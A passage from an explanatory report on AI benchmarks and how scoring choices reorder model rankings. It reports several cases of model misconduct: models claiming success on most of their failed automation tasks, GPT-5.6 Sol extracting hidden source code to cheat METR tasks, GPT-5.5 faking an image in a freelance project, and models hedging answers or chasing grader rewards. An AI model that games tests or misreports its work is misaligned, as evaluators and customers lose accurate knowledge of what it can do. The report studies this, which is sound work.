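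Google leads in text and Anthropic in web design. Fable 5.2, which is also first on the Artificial Analysis index, is only eighth in text, a point behind Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. No OpenAI model is in the top 15 in text, although GPT-6 Astra has been on that board since September. The leading models probably all handle everyday requests well, so voters choose among them largely by their manner. The text ranking is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI has dropped out of the frontier or that Anthropic has made no progress in nine months.

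The ratings on the text board are so close that the leader should win only about 54% of comparisons with the model in tenth place, compared with 61% on the web-design board. New entries' ratings also change quickly. According to IT之家, Fable 5.2 had 1,838 points in web design a week earlier, based on 1,215 votes. It then lost 14 points as more votes came in. Its five-point lead over Opus 5.5 is well within the margin of error.

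K3's first place in web design was one of the main pieces of evidence in Axios' July article *China just erased America's AI lead*. Four months later, K3 had fallen to 22nd on that leaderboard, mostly because newer models had overtaken it, and the highest-ranked Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen4 Max in ninth place. K3 is also 22nd in text, where no Chinese model ranks higher, but it is much further behind the leader in web design. Voters can be expected to prefer K3 to the leader in 28% of web design comparisons, compared with about 44% of text comparisons.

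## What do automation benchmarks reward that other tests do not?

Automation benchmarks reward finished work, such as a corrected customer record, a valuation workbook or a 3D model that a client would accept. By contrast, an arena voter can prefer a web page without reading its code, and a model can pass a question-and-answer test with one correct line. To score well on an automation benchmark, a model has to find instructions that the request doesn't spell out, handle every item on a list and leave everything else unchanged. Designers score this work in very different ways, and their choice of method can decide which model ranks first.

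### How AutomationBench checks a job

Zapier, whose software passes data between business applications, first built AutomationBench to choose models for its own use. In *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026) explain that they looked for customers' workflows that were difficult to set up, then wrote tasks based on these patterns with help from language models. They made the easy tasks harder by adding irrelevant records, near-identical names and company rules that override the obvious choice. The tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources.

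Each task takes place in a small simulated company with its own emails, spreadsheets and customer records. The model has one tool for searching a catalogue of about 500 operations across 47 applications, and another for carrying them out. It works alone and can't ask questions.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives an example. A manager asks the model to mark the "Meridian Corp" deal as won and notify the right team. The sales system contains three deals with similar names. A spreadsheet lists an old exchange rate of 1.10 and a newer one of 1.30, which makes the €120,000 deal worth $156,000. The rule about which team to notify is in an email that the model has to find. When the model stops, a program runs six checks to confirm that the right deal is marked as won, two teams received correct emails, and three other teams received no notice.

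The grading program does not use the model's own account of what it did. This matters because models often report success when they have failed. In the April results, Claude Opus reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. A grader that relied on the closing message would have passed many of these failed attempts.

Most of the benchmark's difficulty is in finding the right information and operations. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model scored 1.5% on it, but 97% on a set of simple tasks with explicit instructions. When given hints about which operations to use, even small models reached roughly 80–100% on the hard tasks. The benchmark therefore measures how thoroughly a model searches more than whether it can operate the software.

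Models with similar scores can also have different strengths. Opus 4.7 scored 9.9% in April and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6%, but each failed about 70% of the tasks the other solved. Some of this difference may be luck.

### How the scoring rule can reverse the order

Zapier gives credit for a task only if every check passes. Artificial Analysis allows partial credit in its own version, AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 private tasks and a limit of 50 turns. It divides the checks into objectives, which the model must achieve, and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the model must not break. If the model breaks any guardrail, it scores zero on the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completed.

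Suppose two models have these results:

| Model | Objectives completed | Tasks with a broken guardrail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 90 × 0.80 = 72 |
| B | 80% | 5% | 80 × 0.95 = 76 |

The arithmetic assumes that each model completes the same share of objectives whether or not it breaks a guardrail. Model B wins by four points, but without the guardrail rule Model A would win 90 to 80. To tie, Model A would have to reduce its violations from 20% of tasks to about 16%.

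Violations lower real models' scores just as much. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 48.6%. The model had completed 73% of the objectives but lost about a third of its credit for breaking guardrails. Gemini 3.5 Flash came third with 42.6%, but it completed 15 objectives per violation, the best ratio of any model. A company worried mainly about damage to its records might have ranked Gemini first.

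The leading models have since improved a great deal. Google's Gemini 4 Neon is now first on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* with 79.3%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 77.8%. Carbon is narrowly ahead on objectives alone, though both round to 94%. Ranking by violations alone would be useless, because a model that does nothing breaks no guardrails. The models with the fewest violations include Gemma 3 12B, a small and much weaker model.

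Zapier's stricter rule magnifies small differences because each task has about 18 checks on average. All-or-nothing scoring had the same effect in the legal test that Kimi K3 led. On Zapier's rule, Carbon scored 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

Shepard and Salimans defend the strict rule by arguing that businesses don't want half-finished workflows. This is convincing for work that nobody will check. If an employee reviews the result, an omission is usually easier to fix than an email to the wrong customer, so the Artificial Analysis rule fits that case better.

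### How other tests judge finished work

Other designers use different tasks and different judges. The table gives recent leaders, from the autumn of 2026 unless it names another date.

| Test | Source of tasks | Scoring | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Experts in 44 occupations | AI judges compare two models' work | Claude Opus 5.5 1,866; Muse Wonder Full 1,857; Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,856 |
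| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Business projects built by industry experts | AI judges use a rubric and compare work | Claude Sonnet 5.5 1,811; Claude Opus 5.5 1,796; Claude Fable 5.2 1,781 |
| Remote Labor Index | Real freelance projects | People compare the work with a freelancer's | Summer: Claude Fable 5 15.8%; Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%; GPT-5.5 6.3% |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | An AI judge uses a rubric | Gemini 4 Argon 82.4%; Claude Sonnet 5.5 75.5%; Claude Opus 5.5 73.5% |
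| METR time horizon | Mostly software, machine learning and security tasks | Length of task completed half the time | Spring: Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours |

Fable 5.2 leads the overall Artificial Analysis index, with GPT-6.2 Astra second, but neither leads any of these tests or AutomationBench-AA.

#### Business documents

OpenAI built GDPval around the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, and in the original version human judges compare a model's work with a professional's. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) puts the average task at seven hours of human work. In February, GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of comparisons, and GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" setting won or tied 71%. If ties didn't count, the scores would be 60% and 50%, and the gap would grow from three points to ten.

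Artificial Analysis uses the 220 public tasks, and its AI judges compare models only with one another, so its ratings can't show whether any model works as well as a professional. The top three models on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* are within ten points of one another, and each rating has a margin of about 26, so their order is close to chance. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind Opus 5.5 on the overall index in October, but on this benchmark it should win about 49% of its comparisons with Opus 5.5. No OpenAI model is among the top 15 entries.

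AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from four simulated projects, in which models must find requirements scattered across thousands of files. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* puts Sonnet 5.5 30 points ahead of Fable 5.2. Each rating has a margin of error of about ten points, so the lead is probably real. The best model from another company is Meta's Muse Wonder Full, 82 points behind Sonnet. OpenAI again has no model in the top 15.

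A high rating on this benchmark doesn't mean the work is ready to use. When the benchmark launched in June, The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that the leader, Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half the criteria.

Two tests of office work can rank the same two models differently. In September, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on Zapier's version of AutomationBench by 41.4% to 31.4%, but trailed it on AA-Briefcase by 1,562 to 1,662, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. Astra may be better at making exact changes to records, and Fable 5.1 at working with long documents. But Anthropic's safety filter also refused some of Fable 5.1's steps, and an older model, Opus 5, handled about 40% of Fable 5.1's AutomationBench tasks. Zapier leaves the result out of its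 rankings by department because it isn't directly comparable. The ten-point gap is therefore poor evidence of Fable 5.1's own ability, though it may fairly reflect what customers would have experienced.

#### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index to test whether good benchmark results lead to real automation. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The projects include animations, floor plans, product designs and music. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5.

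Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least equal to the freelancer's, and the majority decides. When the benchmark launched, the best agent passed only 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by summer 2026. That is about 38 projects, compared with 20 for Opus 4.8 and 15 for GPT-5.5. Chance could easily explain the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but probably not Fable 5's 18-project lead over Opus 4.8.

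Fable 5 also led the overall Artificial Analysis index that July, but only by a point. The index and the freelance benchmark agree less well on older models. Gemini 3 Pro tied with GPT-5.2 for first place on an earlier version of the index, but it passed only three freelance projects while GPT-5.2 passed six. These numbers are too small to show much, though a weakness in visual work would produce the same pattern.

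#### Professional services

In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues (2026) tested models on investment banking, consulting and corporate law, using a benchmark run by the company Mercor. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, professionals spent five to ten days building the files for each imaginary project, then wrote the accompanying tasks and grading criteria.

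The original APEX-Agents judge checked only whether a correct answer was present, so a model could gain by giving several answers to one question. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new judge, introduced in September, that gives zero for a criterion if the model hedges in this way. The instructions also warn models about this. Some older models lost more than 20% compared with the old grading. Fable 5.1 stayed first, but the order below it changed. The revision also replaced or clarified many tasks, so the stricter judge was not the only cause.

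Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* describes a new version of the benchmark, whose 240 tasks reward models that look for a firm's conventions in old messages and documents. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%. Both did much better when they searched, so their habit of not searching seems to have held them back more than a lack of skill.

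Bennett and colleagues also ran each task four times. Fable 5.1 had the best average result for a single attempt, at 68.6%, but GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, solving 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts. A firm that needs dependable work would have a reason to rank Astra first, but not if it can run a job several times and keep the best version, because models with similar averages solved more tasks at least once.

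Gemini 4 Argon ranks first in Mercor's latest figures with 82.4%, about seven points ahead of Sonnet 5.5. Each score has a margin of error of four to five points, so Argon's lead is probably real, but the two-point gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 is too small to show which is better.

#### Length of task

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

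probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which it should succeed half the time. The model usually finishes much faster than a person.

The estimates are very uncertain for the best models because few of the test's tasks are long enough to make them fail. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder.

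GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far a scoring decision can move a model. In some of its runs it exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

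Sol ranks behind Mythos Preview under the standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, and ahead of it under the other two. The standard rule makes sense for employers who want finished work, since a stolen answer would be useless to them. But it may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and it concluded from other evidence that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

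*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new results on a wider set of tasks. The additions include much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one of the added tasks, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful.

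### Do these rankings track economic value?

Finished work is closer to what customers pay for than exam answers are. But a benchmark that grades finished work can still misrepresent a model's value if its judges are biased, its harness suits some models better than others, or its tasks are unlike most real jobs.

#### AI judges

The Remote Labor Index tested whether a language model could replace its human judges. It adjusted an AI judge until the judge agreed with people on the overall success rate of four older systems, then had it evaluate work from two newer models.

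| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge more than doubled both scores but still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and only someone who opened the 3D file would have noticed. An AI judge may therefore be good enough for choosing between models but not for deciding whether their work is acceptable.

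Favouritism by judges is a separate problem, which AA-Briefcase's mixed panel reduces but doesn't remove. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash judges each comparison. All three come from companies with models in the ranking, while Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot have no judge. Suppose the Claude judge chose Claude's work in 60% of comparisons between equally good answers, and the other two judges were neutral. Claude would win 53% overall, a lead of about 23 points. That wouldn't explain Sonnet 5.5's 82-point lead over Meta's best model on AA-Briefcase, but a 23-point bias on GDPval-AA could reverse the nine-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full.

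OpenAI has a judge on the panel but no model in the top 15, so having a judge doesn't guarantee a high place. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will reward. If so, that skill has not brought it near the top of either test of business documents.

#### Harness, turn limits and cost

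Part of the progress on the Remote Labor Index comes from better working conditions for the models. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety now allows up to 24 hours, provides more than 30 professional applications and adds a second agent that criticises the work until it improves. It runs Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex, so the ranking compares whole products. The Center chose this setup because customers use the models in these products and because a weak harness would understate what the models can do.

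Models also score higher on AutomationBench with a simpler set of tools, though the gains vary by model. When Zapier provided only the operations each task needed, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 9.6% to 14.3% and Haiku 4.5's from 1.5% to 3.8%. Brand and Burnham suspect that the 79 tools in the original APEX-Agents harness hurt models' performance, because many of them only repackage functions that models can already use in code.

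The 50-turn limit on AutomationBench probably matters less, because Zapier found that models rarely reached it. Zapier is willing to raise the limit if that changes. In July, GPT-5.5 averaged 25 turns per task and Opus 4.8 averaged 14, so a lower limit would have hurt GPT-5.5 more.

Cost can change how models rank. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 were half a point apart on AutomationBench-AA in July, but Flash cost $0.49 per task and GPT-5.5 $1.32. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the other new models had $50. The Center gave Fable 5 more because, at its higher prices, too many projects would otherwise have run out of budget before they were finished.

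A rough calculation shows what the larger budget could mean for a buyer. If every attempt used its whole budget, the cost per accepted project would be

- Fable 5: $150 / 0.158 = about $950
- GPT-5.5: $50 / 0.0625 = $800
- Opus 4.8: $50 / 0.083 = about $600

Opus 4.8 would then be the best value, and Fable 5 the worst. Most attempts stayed within budget, so the true costs were lower, and using them might change the order. The buyer would also have to pay someone to find the acceptable work among the failures. For comparison, the freelancers charged $633 on average, with a median of $200.

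METR has tried to measure value directly with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a model and a person would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and above $3,300 people were the better investment. One heavily optimised project can't show how the models would compare on ordinary work, but the method puts money, results and human labour on one scale.

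#### Unrepresentative tasks

Automation benchmarks all leave out much of what people do at work. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes jobs that involve talking to clients. AutomationBench favours workflows that are difficult to set up, and its designers made the tasks that models found easy harder. Zapier defends the benchmark by saying that it handles more than two billion tasks a month and so knows what business automation looks like. This experience is good evidence that the benchmark's patterns are realistic, but not that its traps occur as often in real companies. Shepard and Salimans acknowledge the risk and say they could check only samples of the tasks by hand.

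METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that its contractors resemble new employees with little knowledge of the project. Its method also assumes that longer tasks are harder. This holds for software, but on the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as human working time rose. Models could finish some digital art in minutes but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A ranking by time horizon therefore can't substitute for a ranking on freelance work.

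Brand and Burnham expect models that score higher on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index to be more useful, but not to replace whole jobs. The tasks come with fixed instructions, whereas employees often have to ask what a client wants and revise their work after feedback. Models that do well may therefore change a job by taking over individual tasks, which people would still plan and check.

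Epoch AI has since tried current models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. One research organisation's work is a narrow sample, but no developer could have trained its models for that test.

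## What do hard reasoning tests separate that easier tests do not?

Hard reasoning tests can separate models that all score close to 100% on easier tests. The hard problems have definite answers, such as a number or a formula, so they are simpler to grade than the office work in automation benchmarks. Hard tests rank the leading models well only while those models still fail many of the problems.

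### How saturation hides a gap

A model that scores 99% on a test is only two points ahead of one that scores 97%, but its odds of success are about three times as high (99 to 1, compared with about 32 to 1). On a test of 100 questions, that gap is the difference between one mistake and three. Chance alone would typically shift the difference between the scores by about two points, which is as large as the gap itself. The test would need about 400 questions for the gap to be twice its typical error.

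Scores of 39% and 90% are much easier to tell apart. The odds of a correct answer are 0.64 to 1 at the lower score and 9 to 1 at the higher, a fourteenfold difference. Even on 50 questions, the 51-point gap is about six times its typical error. The table shows how the same advantage would look on three tests.

| Test | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly saturated | 97% | 99.8% | 2.8 points |
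| Well matched to the models | 39% | 90% | 51 points |
| Much too hard | 0.2% | 2.7% | 2.5 points |

These models would look level on an average of ten tests like the first, but one would be far ahead on an average of ten like the second. Whoever picks the tests can therefore change the apparent gap just by choosing easier or harder ones.

The third row shows that a test can also be too hard to separate models clearly. When physicists launched CritPt, a test of research-level physics, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 9.1% and GPT-5.1 came second with 4.9%, according to The Decoder. Gemini had about twice the odds of success, but the difference was only three problems in 70.

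GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, has gone from hard to nearly saturated. Experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. By April 2026, the aggregator CodeSOTA listed seven models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek with scores between 89% and 91.9%, a difference of about six questions.

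Two of those models, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 1.2 points apart on GPQA Diamond but 17 points apart when CAISI tested them on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Gaps shrink as scores approach 100%, but this saturation explains only part of the contrast. Opus 4.6 had twice DeepSeek's odds of solving a puzzle, and the same advantage on GPQA Diamond would have given it a score of about 95%, not 91.3%. The two models may be similarly good at science, or errors in GPQA's answer key may keep every model below the mid-90s.

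### Removing the questions that everyone gets right

Questions that all the models answer correctly don't help rank them. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions. All twelve answered 47.1% of them correctly and all twelve missed 3.5%, so only about half of the questions could affect the ranking.

When CritPt v2 came out, seven frontier models each solved the same 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis counts only the other 40 in its index. Suppose one of the seven solved 42 of the 70 problems and another solved 35, for scores of 60% and 50%. On the 40 that count, they solved 12 and 5, for scores of 30% and 12.5%. The order is the same, but the gap grows from 10 points to 17.5.

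Removing the 30 easier problems can make a model outside the original seven look better than it is. If the model fails five of those problems, the failures no longer count. The hard subset is therefore better for ranking the leading models than for measuring how far a weaker model is behind them.

### What the main tests ask

According to Our World in Data, FrontierMath has about 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and about 50 harder ones in Tier 4, and only 12 of all these problems are public. In some runs, models could search the web as well as run code. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says web searches are valid because the problems aren't public and the rules allow looking up mathematics papers.

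Even Tier 4 has become much easier for the leading models. GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, set a record by solving 15 of 48 problems (31%), according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 88% on a corrected version, Digital Applied (2026) reported. That leaves only about six problems on which a stronger model could improve.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro both scored about 87% on Tiers 1–3, but Fable 5 clearly led Tier 4. Fable 5 also did no worse on Tier 4 than on the lower tiers, which suggests that how hard a problem is for mathematicians no longer closely predicts how hard it is for the model.

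Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tests specialist knowledge in more than 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected its questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Its makers have since refined it into HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis gives models no tools on HLE-Diamond, so a good score depends on what a model knows and can work out by itself.

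According to Epoch AI, more than 50 physicists wrote CritPt's problems, which resemble a first research project in physics. A model answers with a number, a formula or a Python function, and a server run by CritPt's authors grades the answer. Artificial Analysis ran the original version without tools, but models can run code in version 2.

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, consists of small interactive games in which a model has to work out the rules, plan its moves and carry them out. According to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on game-playing models, the organisers gave the games to 486 members of the public, with ten first-time players per game. They kept a game only if at least two people completed every level. The human reference for each level is the upper-median number of moves among those who finished it, so players who got stuck don't lower the standard.

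Of the three ARC tests, only ARC-AGI-3 still leaves much room for a better model to outscore Claude Opus 5. In July, Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The next table shows these results together. The HLE scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, and the original CritPt scores come from Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*.

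| Test | Who holds the answers | Leading result | Date (2026) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public | Gemini 3 Pro 91.9% | April | CodeSOTA |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Epoch AI, and OpenAI in part | Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, about 87% | June | Digital Applied |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Epoch AI, and OpenAI in part | Fable 5, about 88% | June | Digital Applied |
| HLE | Public, with a private set held back | Opus 5 and Fable 5, 53% | July | The Decoder |
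| ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize | Opus 5 90.4%, level with earlier records | July | The Decoder |
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize; 25 demonstration games public | Opus 5 30.2% | July | The Decoder |
| HLE-Diamond | Public | Opus 5.5 68% | October | IT之家 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | The test's authors | GPT-6 Astra | October | IT之家 |
| CritPt, original | The test's authors | Fable 5.2 35.7% | Late 2026 | Artificial Analysis |

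The HLE and HLE-Diamond scores are not comparable because Artificial Analysis uses the 2,158 HLE questions without images, while HLE-Diamond uses a different selection that includes images.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Hard tests tend to have a higher share of wrong answer keys. Suppose a pool of 1,000 questions has 30 with a wrong recorded answer, and a strong model answers 90% of the other 970 correctly. It misses 97 of those, and if it never matches a wrong key, it is also marked wrong on all 30 faulty questions. If a designer keeps only these 127 questions, 24% of the test's keys are wrong, up from 3% in the original pool.

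*From Small to Large* found this pattern in its medical tests. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys and judged that 65 of the 107 questions every model missed had a wrong, outdated or ambiguous key. On 94 of the 107, at least eight of the twelve models had agreed on an answer other than the key's. The check also raised doubts about 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Those 445 questions decide the ranking when scores are close, so a model could lose its place by correctly answering some whose keys are wrong. An AI's judgement doesn't prove a key wrong, but such broad agreement among models is a good reason for an expert to recheck it.

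HLE also contained errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced it with 3,000 questions. Its makers then invited the public to report errors, and by April 2025 they had removed the questions that people had correctly flagged. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* explains that they also removed questions a model could easily answer with a web search, replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve, and settled on 2,500. The models' scores hardly changed. HLE-Diamond came out of another round of cleaning, which suggests that the first round missed some problems.

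FrontierMath's second version, in June 2026, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together about two-fifths of the original set. Digital Applied reports that all models' scores rose but their ranking stayed much the same, so the errors had mainly caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

Wrong answer keys can distort the size of the gap between models more than their order. If a fifth of the keys are wrong and no model matches them by accident, a perfect model scores 80% and every gap shrinks by a fifth. Corrections also make old and new results hard to compare. Kimi K3 scored 39% on Tier 4 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, but the 31% comes from the uncorrected version. The blogger scaling01 placed K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro despite its higher score.

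### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and its models compete on it. OpenAI also had exclusive access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. OpenAI could in principle have trained on the 28, or tried several training methods and kept whichever did best on them.

The results show no sign that the models were trained on the solutions. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had (18%) and 10 of the 20 that it didn't have (50%). An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight problems over two runs, including five that OpenAI didn't have. Training on the solutions should have led to higher scores on the problems OpenAI had.

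The comparison is less reassuring than it looks because the 20 held-out problems were probably easier for models, which could hide a small benefit from access. Even on so few problems, chance would rarely produce a 32-point difference. A better check would compare OpenAI's models with other companies' models on both sets. If access helped unfairly, OpenAI's models would do unusually well on the 28 problems.

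Anthropic's Fable 5 led Tier 4 in June, which matters more for the ranking. Whatever advantage OpenAI had wasn't enough to keep its models in first place.

### Easy questions asked repeatedly

Google has tried to separate the leading models without making the questions harder. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people should find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the test measures whether a model succeeds consistently across the variants and repeated attempts.

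On a single attempt, the five best of 18 models scored between 96% and 98%, a spread of two points. When they had to be consistent, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, a spread of about 12 points.

Requiring several correct attempts in a row separates models with similar accuracy because small error rates compound. If errors are independent, a model that succeeds 97% of the time gets four attempts in a row right 89% of the time, while a model that succeeds 99% of the time does so 96% of the time. The gap grows from two points to more than seven, and over 16 attempts it would be about 24.

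A consistency score can also distinguish models with the same average. Suppose one model always fails the same 3% of prompts, while another has a 3% chance of failing any prompt. Both score 97% on a single attempt. Over four attempts, the first model still scores 97%, whether it has to succeed every time or only once. The second scores 89% if it has to succeed every time and almost 100% if it only has to succeed once. The five leaders were more like the second model, because each solved every family at least once.

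GPT-5 Pro showed the same inconsistency on much harder problems. It solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same, for a total of eight different problems. The two runs used different software, which may account for some of the difference.

Humanity's First Exam doesn't show how often models fail at everyday requests. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models got it wrong, so the prompts aren't typical, even though they are easy for people. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the ranking is less relevant to a customer who works only with text than to one who needs a model to read diagrams.

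Requiring consistency changed the leader on APEX-Agents, and it also does so on AA-AnalystAgent, a set of 80 tasks in which models answer questions from spreadsheets and documents. On a single attempt, Inkling 2 Small leads with 71.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*. If a model must succeed on all five attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 62.5%.

### Do the leaders on hard tests also lead in ordinary work?

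The model that leads a hard reasoning test sometimes also leads tests of practical work. In early July, Fable 5 had the best result on FrontierMath Tier 4 and led all eight of the Artificial Analysis indexes for professional work, agents and coding. Opus 5.5 was first on HLE-Diamond in October and is also first on GDPval-AA, although its lead there is within the margin of error.

In July, Opus 5 took first place on the overall Artificial Analysis index with 61 points but trailed GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra on CritPt, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's results on office work are also mixed. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, the October leader on CritPt's hard subset, led GDP.pdf in September, with Sol second. But no OpenAI model is in the top 15 on GDPval-AA or AA-Briefcase, where the model has to produce finished files and not just an answer.

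Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest exception. It scored 37% on HLE-Diamond and Opus 5.5 scored 68%, so Opus had about 3.6 times the odds of answering a question correctly, which corresponds to a lead of about 220 Elo points. On GDPval-AA, Opus leads by only 10 points. The units aren't quite equivalent, but the conversion is unlikely to explain such a large difference. HLE-Diamond tests rare knowledge, whereas models taking GDPval-AA have web search and the client's files, so a model that knows less can look things up.

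Hard tests are probably better at predicting work that resembles them. FrontierMath scores rose steeply in the year AI systems began to contribute to research mathematics, and Kelly and colleagues cite formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the motion of fluids. Scale AI, however, says that a high HLE score would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research independently.

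ARC-AGI-3 is meant to predict how well a model copes with unfamiliar tasks. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, which ARC Prize attributes to better reasoning. The previous record was 7.8%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, although ARC Prize put Anthropic's Fable-class models at around 20%. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 was statistically level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined its rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The higher ARC-AGI-3 score could reflect both better reasoning and practice, but only better reasoning would help a customer whose problem looks nothing like a puzzle game.

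## Why do models look stronger on public tests and on tests their developers chose?

When a company launches a model, it chooses which test results to publish, and it may have trained the model for tests it knew in advance. Results from outside testers are often less favourable, especially when the tasks are private. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its V4 Pro model looked about two months behind the best American models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put it about eight months behind using a different set of tests. The two sets differ in several ways, so private tasks can't explain the whole gap between the two estimates.

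### What developers publish

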